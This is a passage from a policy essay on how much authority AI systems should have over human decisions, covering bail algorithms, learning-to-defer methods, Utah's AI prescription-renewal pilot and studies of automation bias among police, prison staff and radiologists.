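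Executives at rival companies were already objecting to the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, and Mills (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. He distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said that more autonomy for AI in such tasks is often desirable and "will save a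 lot of lives", but that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses.

He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that the reply did not address his earlier remarks on the topic, and Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

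Amodei's statements are consistent if by "life-critical" cases he means tasks such as driving. On that reading, he accepts the argument from accuracy for some decisions and rejects it for others, because he thinks people should sometimes keep control even when they decide worse. His distinction is hard to apply in a courtroom, where predicting whether a defendant will come back for trial looks like a task, but jailing him is an act of government. The comparison with cars is also hard to extend to medicine. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash, and crashes are easy to count, whereas patients with the same illness may want different things from treatment.

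### Whether to decide by prediction at all

Some critics think that whether a judge or a machine forecasts better is the wrong question to start with. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that predictions about individuals' futures are usually a poor basis for deciding their cases. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. From 47 possible examples, they chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, a risk score used by American courts. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight.

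Several of these flaws cast doubt on the claim that a system is "measurably better". Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record who was arrested, and police watch some groups more closely than others. A score could predict arrests better than every judge and still predict crime poorly. Past decisions can also distort the data. One hospital algorithm learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of being readmitted. Their risk was lower only because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A system that acted on that pattern could have denied them that care.

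Results from one place may also fail to hold in another. The American software company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals had used the tool by the time a later study, cited by Wang and colleagues, measured its score at 0.63.

Their most basic criticism is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Setting a high bail because of a predicted risk can itself make reoffending more likely. A court that only asks who will miss a hearing may overlook ways to help people attend. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which all four critics wrote with many others, treats a prediction system as a policy intervention once it is in use. If so, a bail algorithm should be judged by what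 happens to defendants and the public after a court adopts it, and its accuracy on old cases doesn't measure that.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. Their argument applies much more clearly to bail decisions than to reading breast X-rays, because a cancer is already there when the X-ray is read, while a defendant has not yet decided whether to come to court.

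Defenders of accuracy can reply that human decisions rest on predictions too. A judge who detains someone as a flight risk is predicting that the person will flee, usually from less data and without a published error rate. Judges also see arrests rather than undetected crimes. Bradford Hill's point about doctors applies to judges, whose experience is also a collection of past cases. Anyone who rejects the algorithm because outcomes are hard to predict seems bound to reject the judge's hunch for the same reason.

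The critics concede that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative would do serious harm. But they see alternatives other than a judge making the same forecast. A legislature could write simple categories after public debate, or a college could draw lots among qualified applicants, although the critics doubt that a lottery would suit bail. A court could also help defendants attend their hearings, which might prevent more absences than forecasting them better would.

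## The case for a limited power to overrule

Supporters of the third view would grant machines authority piece by piece, depending on the type of case, the direction of the decision (releasing a defendant or detaining him, say) and the system's record on earlier decisions that people checked. A hospital could let its software overrule radiologists on some scans and leave the rest to them. It could also let the software call a woman back for tests but not send her home.

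Supporters of a limited power to overrule accept much of the argument from accuracy. They also agree that people deserve reasons for a decision and someone to answer for it, but mainly when the decision goes against them, since a person who gets a loan rarely asks how the lender scored him. However, a decision that favors one person can harm another. If a machine releases a defendant who later robs a shopkeeper, the shopkeeper may want to know who let him out.

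### Power in one direction

The humanitarian-aid rule in *AllotNet*, which lets software queue families for review but not reject them, is based on how much harm a mistake would do. Its designer, Mark Nowak, is happy for technology to change the work quickly where a mistake would mean a wasted trip for an aid worker, but wants change to be slow where a mistake would mean a family loses its aid.

Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of those it should have reached. The rule rests on a judgement that wrongly refusing a hungry family is worse than wrongly helping one that could have managed. It can't rest on other methods being more accurate, because the government's option of choosing by area would have missed between 55% and 67% of eligible households.

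Nowak's software only ranks families. A stronger one-way rule would let a machine make the favourable decision itself:

| Setting | The machine may | Only a person may | Mistake the machine can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | release | detain | freeing someone who then offends |
| Breast screening | recall for tests | send home | recalling a healthy woman |
| Aid | approve | refuse | helping a family that does not qualify |

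Some American states have similar rules for health insurance, which let software approve a claim but require a person to make any denial. The German screening alert, or "safety net", acts in the same direction as the example in the second row but is weaker, because a radiologist can dismiss it.

A one-way rule lets the machine add false negatives in bail decisions but false positives in breast screening, so "the machine may only be cautious" would not work as a general principle. Somebody has to decide which mistake is worse in each setting before choosing the direction in which the machine may overrule people.

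Even then, they have to decide how freely the system may overrule judges. Suppose judges detain 300 defendants and the system frees 100 of them. If 90 of those commit no crime and ten do, the system has removed 90 false positives and added ten false negatives. That is an improvement only if one such crime is less than nine times as bad as one needless detention.

One-way rules protect people less when money is short. If a budget covers 1,000 families and 1,500 apply, the family that the software ranks 1,400th gets nothing unless a reviewer moves it into the top 1,000, which pushes another family out. The ranking therefore decides most of the result, even though the software has rejected nobody. This is a particular concern for aid, because official development assistance fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025.

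The machine's power to release some defendants may also affect how judges treat the rest. A judge who knows that the machine could have released a defendant but didn't may take that as a sign of danger. The machine would then be influencing detentions that it has no power to order. A court could reduce this influence by having judges decide before they learn the machine's decision, but they would then spend time on defendants the machine would have released anyway.

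The rule also assumes that a person is available to review the cases the software doesn't refer. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where clinics can use software to read chest X-rays because radiologists are scarce. If the software could refer patients for further tests but never clear them, everyone it didn't refer would have to wait for a human reader, who might not be available. If it can clear them, some people with tuberculosis will go home untreated and may infect others. A clinic with no reader might reasonably let the software clear the patients with the lowest scores, which a one-way rule would forbid.

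### Choosing who takes each case

A second design lets the machine decide in either direction, but only in cases where it is likely to do better than a person. Computer scientists call the method learning to defer, a name that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel gave it in 2018. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Collect past cases that include the machine's prediction, the person's decision and the correct answer.
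2. For each kind of case *x*, estimate how often the machine is wrong, *e*ₘ(*x*), and how often the person is wrong, *e*ₕ(*x*).
3. Give a new case to the machine if *e*ₘ(*x*) is lower than *e*ₕ(*x*), and otherwise to the person.

If one type of error is worse than another, the designers compare expected harm instead of error rates. They multiply the chance of each error by how bad it would be and add the results. They can also include the cost of the person's time, in which case the machine decides more cases.

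Imagine that a hospital has 1,000 scans of three kinds:

| Kind of scan | Number | Machine's errors | Doctor's errors | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 7 | 21 | machine |
| Blurred | 200 | 20 | 16 | doctor |
| After surgery | 100 | 25 | 10 | doctor |
| Total | 1,000 | 52 | 47 | 33 errors if divided |

The doctor makes fewer errors overall than the AI system, so a hospital that had to choose one of them to read every scan would choose the doctor. Dividing the scans between them cuts errors from 47 to 33 and leaves the doctor only 300 to read.

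Maithra Raghu and colleagues made this argument in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019). They pointed out that a hospital has to decide which cases to give an algorithm, while people had focused on whether the algorithm could beat doctors. For each of a set of retinal photographs from people with diabetes, they estimated how likely the algorithm and the doctors were to make a mistake. They then ranked the images by the difference and assigned the doctors' limited time where it would help most. Even simple versions of this triage did better than automating everything.

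Google DeepMind and its collaborators published a more practical version, CoDoC, in 2023. It can be added to an existing AI system and doesn't need access to the images, only the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the eventual diagnosis for a set of past patients. From these, it learns the range of scores in which clinicians made better decisions than the AI. If a new patient's score falls inside that range, CoDoC passes the case to the clinicians. Otherwise, it accepts the AI's answer.

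CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers on stored records from British breast screening, with the same rate of missed cancers. It would also have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems the researchers tried. The gains therefore depended on the AI system, and a hospital could not assume them for one that nobody had tested with CoDoC.

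A theorem helps explain why the past cases are needed. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers two or more predictors whose probabilities are accurate on average, so that it rains on 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. It proves that no fixed rule for combining their probabilities into yes-or-no answers can guarantee doing at least as well as the least accurate predictor, unless the rule almost always follows the same one. Following the more confident predictor does not provide this guarantee, even when that predictor is very close to certain. One exception is letting a predictor step in only to correct "obvious" errors, which resembles the most modest version of the middle view.

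The theorem does not rule out learning to defer, because designers who have past cases can see who tends to be right when the two disagree, which the probabilities alone don't show. But designers can't always collect those cases. A bail court doesn't have the correct answer for anyone it detained, so the second step would compare the machine with judges on released defendants only. Rare cases are also difficult. In the hospital example, 20 errors against 16 on blurred scans could easily be chance. Sending those scans to the wrong reader would do little harm, but a wrong estimate for an unusual kind of patient could do a lot.

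### How people respond to the division

Learning to defer treats a doctor's error rate on each kind of scan as fixed. But that rate may depend on which scans the software leaves to her and what output it shows her. An average error rate measured when doctors read every scan may not hold once they read only the difficult ones, perhaps with the AI's answer on the screen.

The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky address this problem in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2025 working paper revised in 2026, by replacing the fixed error rate with a measured response. For each probability *p* that the AI might report, they measure how often people decide correctly after seeing it, and call this *V*(*p*). The curve is a "sufficient statistic": a designer who knows it doesn't need a theory of why people behave as they do, because laziness, distrust and overconfidence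 affect the design only through *V*.

The designer can then compare letting the AI decide alone with showing its prediction to a person. If the AI assigns probability *p* to a claim, and its probabilities are accurate, the AI alone will be correct with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. A person who sees the prediction will be correct with probability *V*(*p*). Suppose people are right 91% of the time when the AI's probability is 95%, because they sometimes reject good advice. The AI should decide those cases alone. If people are right 75% of the time when the AI's probability is 60%, the person should decide.

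An online experiment tested this by having people check whether statements were true. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Nearly all the gain came from automation, since showing people the prediction in the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

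This is good evidence for dividing cases, and it casts doubt on the common practice of showing AI advice to everyone. But doctors may differ from online fact-checkers, so a hospital would have to measure its own curve. Fact-checkers also seldom know anything about a statement that a computer couldn't look up. In Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg, the table gives a high-confidence prediction that is wrong, and a policy of automating confident cases would use it. The policy suits work where such surprises are rare or where the system can prompt someone to report them first.

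### Earning authority in Utah

Utah is testing whether a system can gain authority in stages. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). About 190 medicines qualify, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

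Utah's rule is one-way as well. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the request to a doctor, but it may not start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor's review. One small gap is that a patient whose pill bottle the software can't read gets an email address for technical support, which may seem little different from a refusal to someone who has run out of tablets.

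The direction makes sense if going without a medicine is usually worse than continuing one that needs review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Matt Pavelle, who co-leads Doctronic, blames missed medication for 125,000 preventable American deaths a year. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, sees a risk in continuing a medicine without review. Nonalgorithmic quotes him as saying that after six months he often finds a patient's "medical history or situation has changed".

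In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. The company prefers a figure of 97%, which counts a case as agreement if either the first doctor or a second one approved. The AI judged renewal inappropriate in the other 28% of cases, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those. All these reviewers worked with Doctronic. They could judge whether a renewal looked right on the information the AI had gathered, but their agreement doesn't show whether it was good for the patient. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefits.

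The pilot has moved slowly. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon, but about a month later doctors were still approving every one. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to state data from a local investigation cited by Nonalgorithmic. In 13 renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. Nonalgorithmic also reports that the quota of 250 applies to each group of medicines, which would help explain the delay. The original agreement ran for 12 months with one possible extension, and the service still appeared to be open in mid-November.

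Even a perfect first phase would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a share *e* of renewals are dangerous, the chance that doctors find none in *n* reviews is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is about 5% for 250 reviews and a rate of 1.2%. So 250 clean reviews would be fairly strong evidence against a rate above 1.2%, but they could not exclude a rate of 1%, or 1,000 dangerous renewals in every 100,000. After 1,250 clean reviews, the 1.2% figure would fall to about 0.24%. The agreement lists measures such as the AI's approval rate and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no pass marks for them.

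In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the service already met the standard of care. That was a sound reason to let the first phase continue, but it would not justify the last phase, when most renewals would reach patients without a doctor having seen them.

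### Whether the limits hold

A common objection is that the limits will loosen over time. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, warns that people agree to one use of AI and "pretty quickly" get far more than they imagined. By the time of her warning, Utah had cleared a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs.

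Her warning looks better founded since October. When state officials answered the licensing board in April, they stressed that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. That limit had not changed by October, when Utah approved another company's AI to write first prescriptions for acne. Doctors will review that AI's work in three stages, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two more pilots that the state added, for refills and for pelvic-floor therapy plans. All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

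Supporters can answer that authority is supposed to grow as evidence comes in. Utah can also cancel the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason. The state's oversight has improved in one respect. An early commentary by Mello found no plans for an independent evaluation of Doctronic, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, but the state announced the October pilots together with outside evaluators (Stevens 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Still, it approved those pilots before it had finished checking Doctronic's results. Ten volunteer clinicians were doing that work in November, according to Nonalgorithmic. This kind of growth doesn't meet the middle view's requirement that growth in authority depend on the record.

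People can also game a one-way rule. If only approvals are automatic, anyone who wants one has a reason to learn which answers produce it. A patient who would rather avoid an appointment might not mention a side effect. An honest patient can cause the same problem by forgetting to mention a blood test. Researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records. Outside testers had also found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system.

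Designers can make gaming harder by checking what people say against other sources. Doctronic's AI looks up pharmacy data, and if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the request goes to a doctor. Designers can also keep the AI out of cases where people have the most to gain from cheating, which is one reason to exclude controlled drugs. Neither safeguard addresses Doctronic's own incentives. Under its agreement, approval rates and speed are among the measures of success, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests.

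Another objection is that a good record may not predict how a system will treat new patients. Tuning makes this objection harder to answer, because once the company has adjusted the AI, the version that doctors reviewed is no longer the one in use. Early users of an online service could also be younger or healthier than later ones, and 250 patients spread over some 190 medicines provide very little evidence about any one drug. Reviewers who sample 10% of renewals each month would be slow to notice a decline, because they will see only about one dangerous renewal in ten.

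Supporters of earned authority should want it to lapse when the software, the medicines or the patients change substantially. Doctors don't have to requalify before treating a new kind of patient, though their records also go out of date. But a doctor's mistakes affect her own patients, while a faulty update can affect everyone who uses the system on the same day. If every update restarted the full review, doctors might never stop reviewing. It would take less of their time to run the new version silently beside the old one and send them the requests on which the two disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch errors that both versions share.

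## Whether officials and clinicians catch a machine's mistakes

The power to reject a machine's answer protects people only if someone uses it when the machine is wrong. Utah's scheme also depends on doctors catching errors, because the AI there gains independence through their reviews of its work. One measure of reviewers is their departure rate, the share of a system's results that they change. Staff in several public agencies have reportedly changed 5% or less, and critics often take such figures as proof that nobody is checking.

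When staff rarely change a system's results, they may be missing its errors, or the system may rarely be wrong. Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and staff change a share *h* of its wrong results and a share *f* of its right ones. The departure rate, the share of all results that staff change, is then *d* = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and staff correct every error but change nothing else, the rate is 5%. It is also about 5% if the system is wrong 30% of the time and staff correct only a tenth of its errors while spoiling 3% of its right results. Staff cannot have corrected more than *d*/*e* of the errors, so a low rate is damning only when the system is known to be wrong much more often than they intervene. If a fifth of the results are wrong and staff change 5% of all results, at least three-quarters of the errors remain.

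### Police, prison and job-centre scores

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. When a woman reports him, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up their weights and gives the case one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which Eticas carried out without access to the system's code or data.

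Officers left the risk level unchanged in 95% of cases, and Eticas concludes that they treat it as more than a recommendation. However, the figure comes from a 2014 study, before police adopted the 2019 questionnaire. If officers could not lower the level in 2014 either, the 95% includes cases in which they thought it was too high. The rate can also miss some disagreement, because an officer who suspects danger while filling in the form can mark a doubtful indicator as present, which may raise the level without counting as a change.

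The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the death of Lobna Hemid, whom the VioGén algorithm rated as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police could have raised the rating but accepted it, and she went home without further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. One case can't show how often officers miss such dangers, and the article reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall.

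Officers may also hesitate to raise a risk level because protection is scarce. In 2021, 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels, and VioGén's designers had set the cut-offs partly to match the resources available. An officer who raises a level is therefore asking colleagues for help they may struggle to provide.

Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. It scores 43 risk factors, and its conclusions go into the report that a judge typically receives when a prisoner applies for parole, according to Euronews (2024). Staff can disagree with the system, and press reports say they change about 3% of its results. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says only that staff evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in "the great majority of the cases".

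Much of this agreement with RisCanvi may be justified. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the system, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts. The Catalan Justice Department says an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found "a robust predictive capacity", according to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*. The same article reports that two academics found mismatches in some of RisCanvi's predictions.

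However, Castillo Ocaranza also finds that RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than the experts. If experts working alone would be harsher, they should disagree with it fairly often. Their near-total agreement suggests that the score influences their judgement, in this case towards release. That may be good if the experts are too harsh, but it means a judge who sees the staff and the algorithm agree isn't seeing two independent opinions.

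The low rate at which staff overrule the system is hardest to defend in Poland, which in 2014 began sorting unemployed people into three profiles by their "employment potential". Staff reportedly changed fewer than 1% of the results. Yet an official evaluation found that 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Staff with such a low opinion of the system are unlikely to have agreed with 99% of its results.

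The design of the Polish system helps explain why officials left people's profiles alone. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. A third of unemployed people were in profile III, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* points out that they could not appeal either. The government decided to scrap the system after the human rights commissioner challenged its legal basis in the Constitutional Court.

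### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain's Post Office scandal, many people noticed the computer's mistakes but had no power to correct them. The Post Office introduced Horizon, which was accounting software and not AI, in its branches from 1999. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, were liable for shortfalls under their contracts, and many phoned the helpline to say that the figures were wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

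English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. A subpostmaster could hardly do that, because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon software, held the records of its faults. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions.

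Each of those cases went through human investigators, prosecutors and a court. Another official would probably not have helped if they had relied on the same printout. The Post Office also had a strong interest in defending Horizon, because admitting a fault in one case would have cast doubt on the others. The scandal shows that a series of human decisions can depend on one faulty record, though it doesn't show how often people defer to AI.

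### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can plant errors and count how many people catch them, which is rarely possible in real agencies. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

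These gaps probably exaggerate the harm. They compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the error rate was far higher than in systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, did include readings without AI. Radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up scan after looking at the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions. On three of them they also saw invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The researchers varied whether the radiologists thought the AI result would stay in the patient's file and whether a box marked the suspicious area. The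 table shows their errors on those 12 X-rays:

| AI result | Cancers missed when the AI result was "normal" | Needless follow-ups when the AI result was "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Kept on file, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists did better with AI when its result was correct, so the experiment doesn't show that they would be better off without it. Only five radiologists remained in the analysis and only four of the planted errors were missed cancers, so each figure in the first column is based on just 20 readings. Still, the effect of wrong results was large, and these radiologists had got nearly all of the same cancers right without AI.

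A more recent study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, used a real commercial tool. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without the tool and again six weeks later with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The median share of cancers missed by the tool that readers caught fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. But the share of healthy women that readers correctly cleared, among those whose images the tool had wrongly flagged, rose from 21% to 39%.

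A false alarm misled readers in the chest X-ray experiment, but in this one readers handled images with false alarms better than they had without AI. This may be because the tool gave each area it marked a suspicion score. On one normal mammogram, the scores were only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked that image when working alone, but only two did with the tool, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. When the tool misses a cancer, readers have no mark to check and must search the rest of the image as carefully as they would without help. Eye-tracking cameras recorded their gaze settling slightly less often on images with missed cancers.

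Experience helps people catch a machine's mistakes in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulging arteries. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the figure stayed at 63%. But experienced readers did worse with wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, so a hospital can't assume that its experienced readers will catch the AI's mistakes.

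Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Those given advice with errors planted in three cases reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice was about as harmful when doctors thought it came from a human expert. People may therefore be deferring to any source that seems authoritative, in which case a second human opinion could mislead them too.

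The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would reject discriminatory advice from an AI system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from a system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to reject a recommendation.

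Bias is especially hard to catch one case at a time. A recruiter who sees the system rank Marco above Giulia may find a good reason for it in their CVs. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations, which an individual recruiter has no opportunity to do.

Radiologists don't report being so deferential. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression of a scan. They thought the tool raised too many false alarms, and people may distrust a poor tool more than a good one. But people can also be influenced without noticing, so surveys are weaker evidence than tests with planted errors.

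### The child-welfare screeners who resisted

The best evidence that staff can catch errors in real work comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016 screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculates from administrative records. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

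For a time, a technical glitch made the system miscalculate some of the data behind the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that screeners had seen with what the scores should have been. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

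The screeners had two advantages over the radiologists. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the algorithm did not use, and they could look up many of the family's records themselves. If a score seemed low for a family with a long history of serious reports, they had independent grounds for doubting it. A radiologist usually works from the same image as the AI system, so one who is unsure what it shows may have nothing else to check the AI's answer against.

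A corrected score shows what the algorithm should have produced, not whether the child was in danger, and screeners did follow some of the wrong scores. Still, the study's result contradicts the claim that people with the final say inevitably approve whatever the machine recommends. It also suggests that an agency can improve its chances of catching the machine's mistakes by giving staff information from other sources.

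### Why people let errors stand

Lack of time is an obvious reason why people fail to correct a machine's mistakes. Eticas cites research that found Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's scores when the pandemic increased their workload. Disagreeing also takes longer than agreeing. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) imagines an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, although an AI tool has flagged it as probably cancerous. To reject the alert, the doctor must reassure the patient, document the decision and justify not doing a biopsy. If the doctor accepts it, the patient may have a needless biopsy, but nobody will ask the doctor to explain.

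Staff also need information that the machine's error has not affected. The Allegheny screeners had it, but the judges who convicted subpostmasters on Horizon's figures did not. Even good independent information about each patient will not reveal every fault. The Epic sepsis tool, for example, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in one large evaluation, but the hospitals using it had not noticed. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge the tool's performance across a population.

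Some people recognise an error and have no authority to act on it. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, was sure a sepsis alert was wrong because it had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. She believed she needed a doctor's approval to ignore it and could face discipline if she was mistaken, so she drew the patient's blood. The test found no sepsis. Her hospital replied that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses should use their judgement and contact the doctor. If so, the hospital had not made her authority clear to her.

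Her situation does not seem unique. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those, only 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, while 31% said they were not and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. If a nurse can't refuse an alert, it works much like a machine override, even though it is officially advice.

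Fear of blame can keep people from disagreeing with a machine even when they have the time and authority to do so. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists ordered more needless follow-ups when they thought the AI's result would stay on file than when they thought it would be deleted (86.0% against 80.5%). This difference was small, and the corresponding difference in missed cancers could have been due to chance. But Bernstein and colleagues suggest a sensible motive for going along with the AI, since agreeing with it is legally safer when its result is on record.

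### How jurors judge disagreement

Bernstein's team tested that suspicion by asking more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. Participants read about a radiologist facing a lawsuit for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the case involved AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether jurors learned its error rate.

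In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had found it (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had also missed it.

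Telling jurors about the AI's errors made them more lenient towards radiologists. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third if they were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bernstein, quoted by Brown University, explains that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes.

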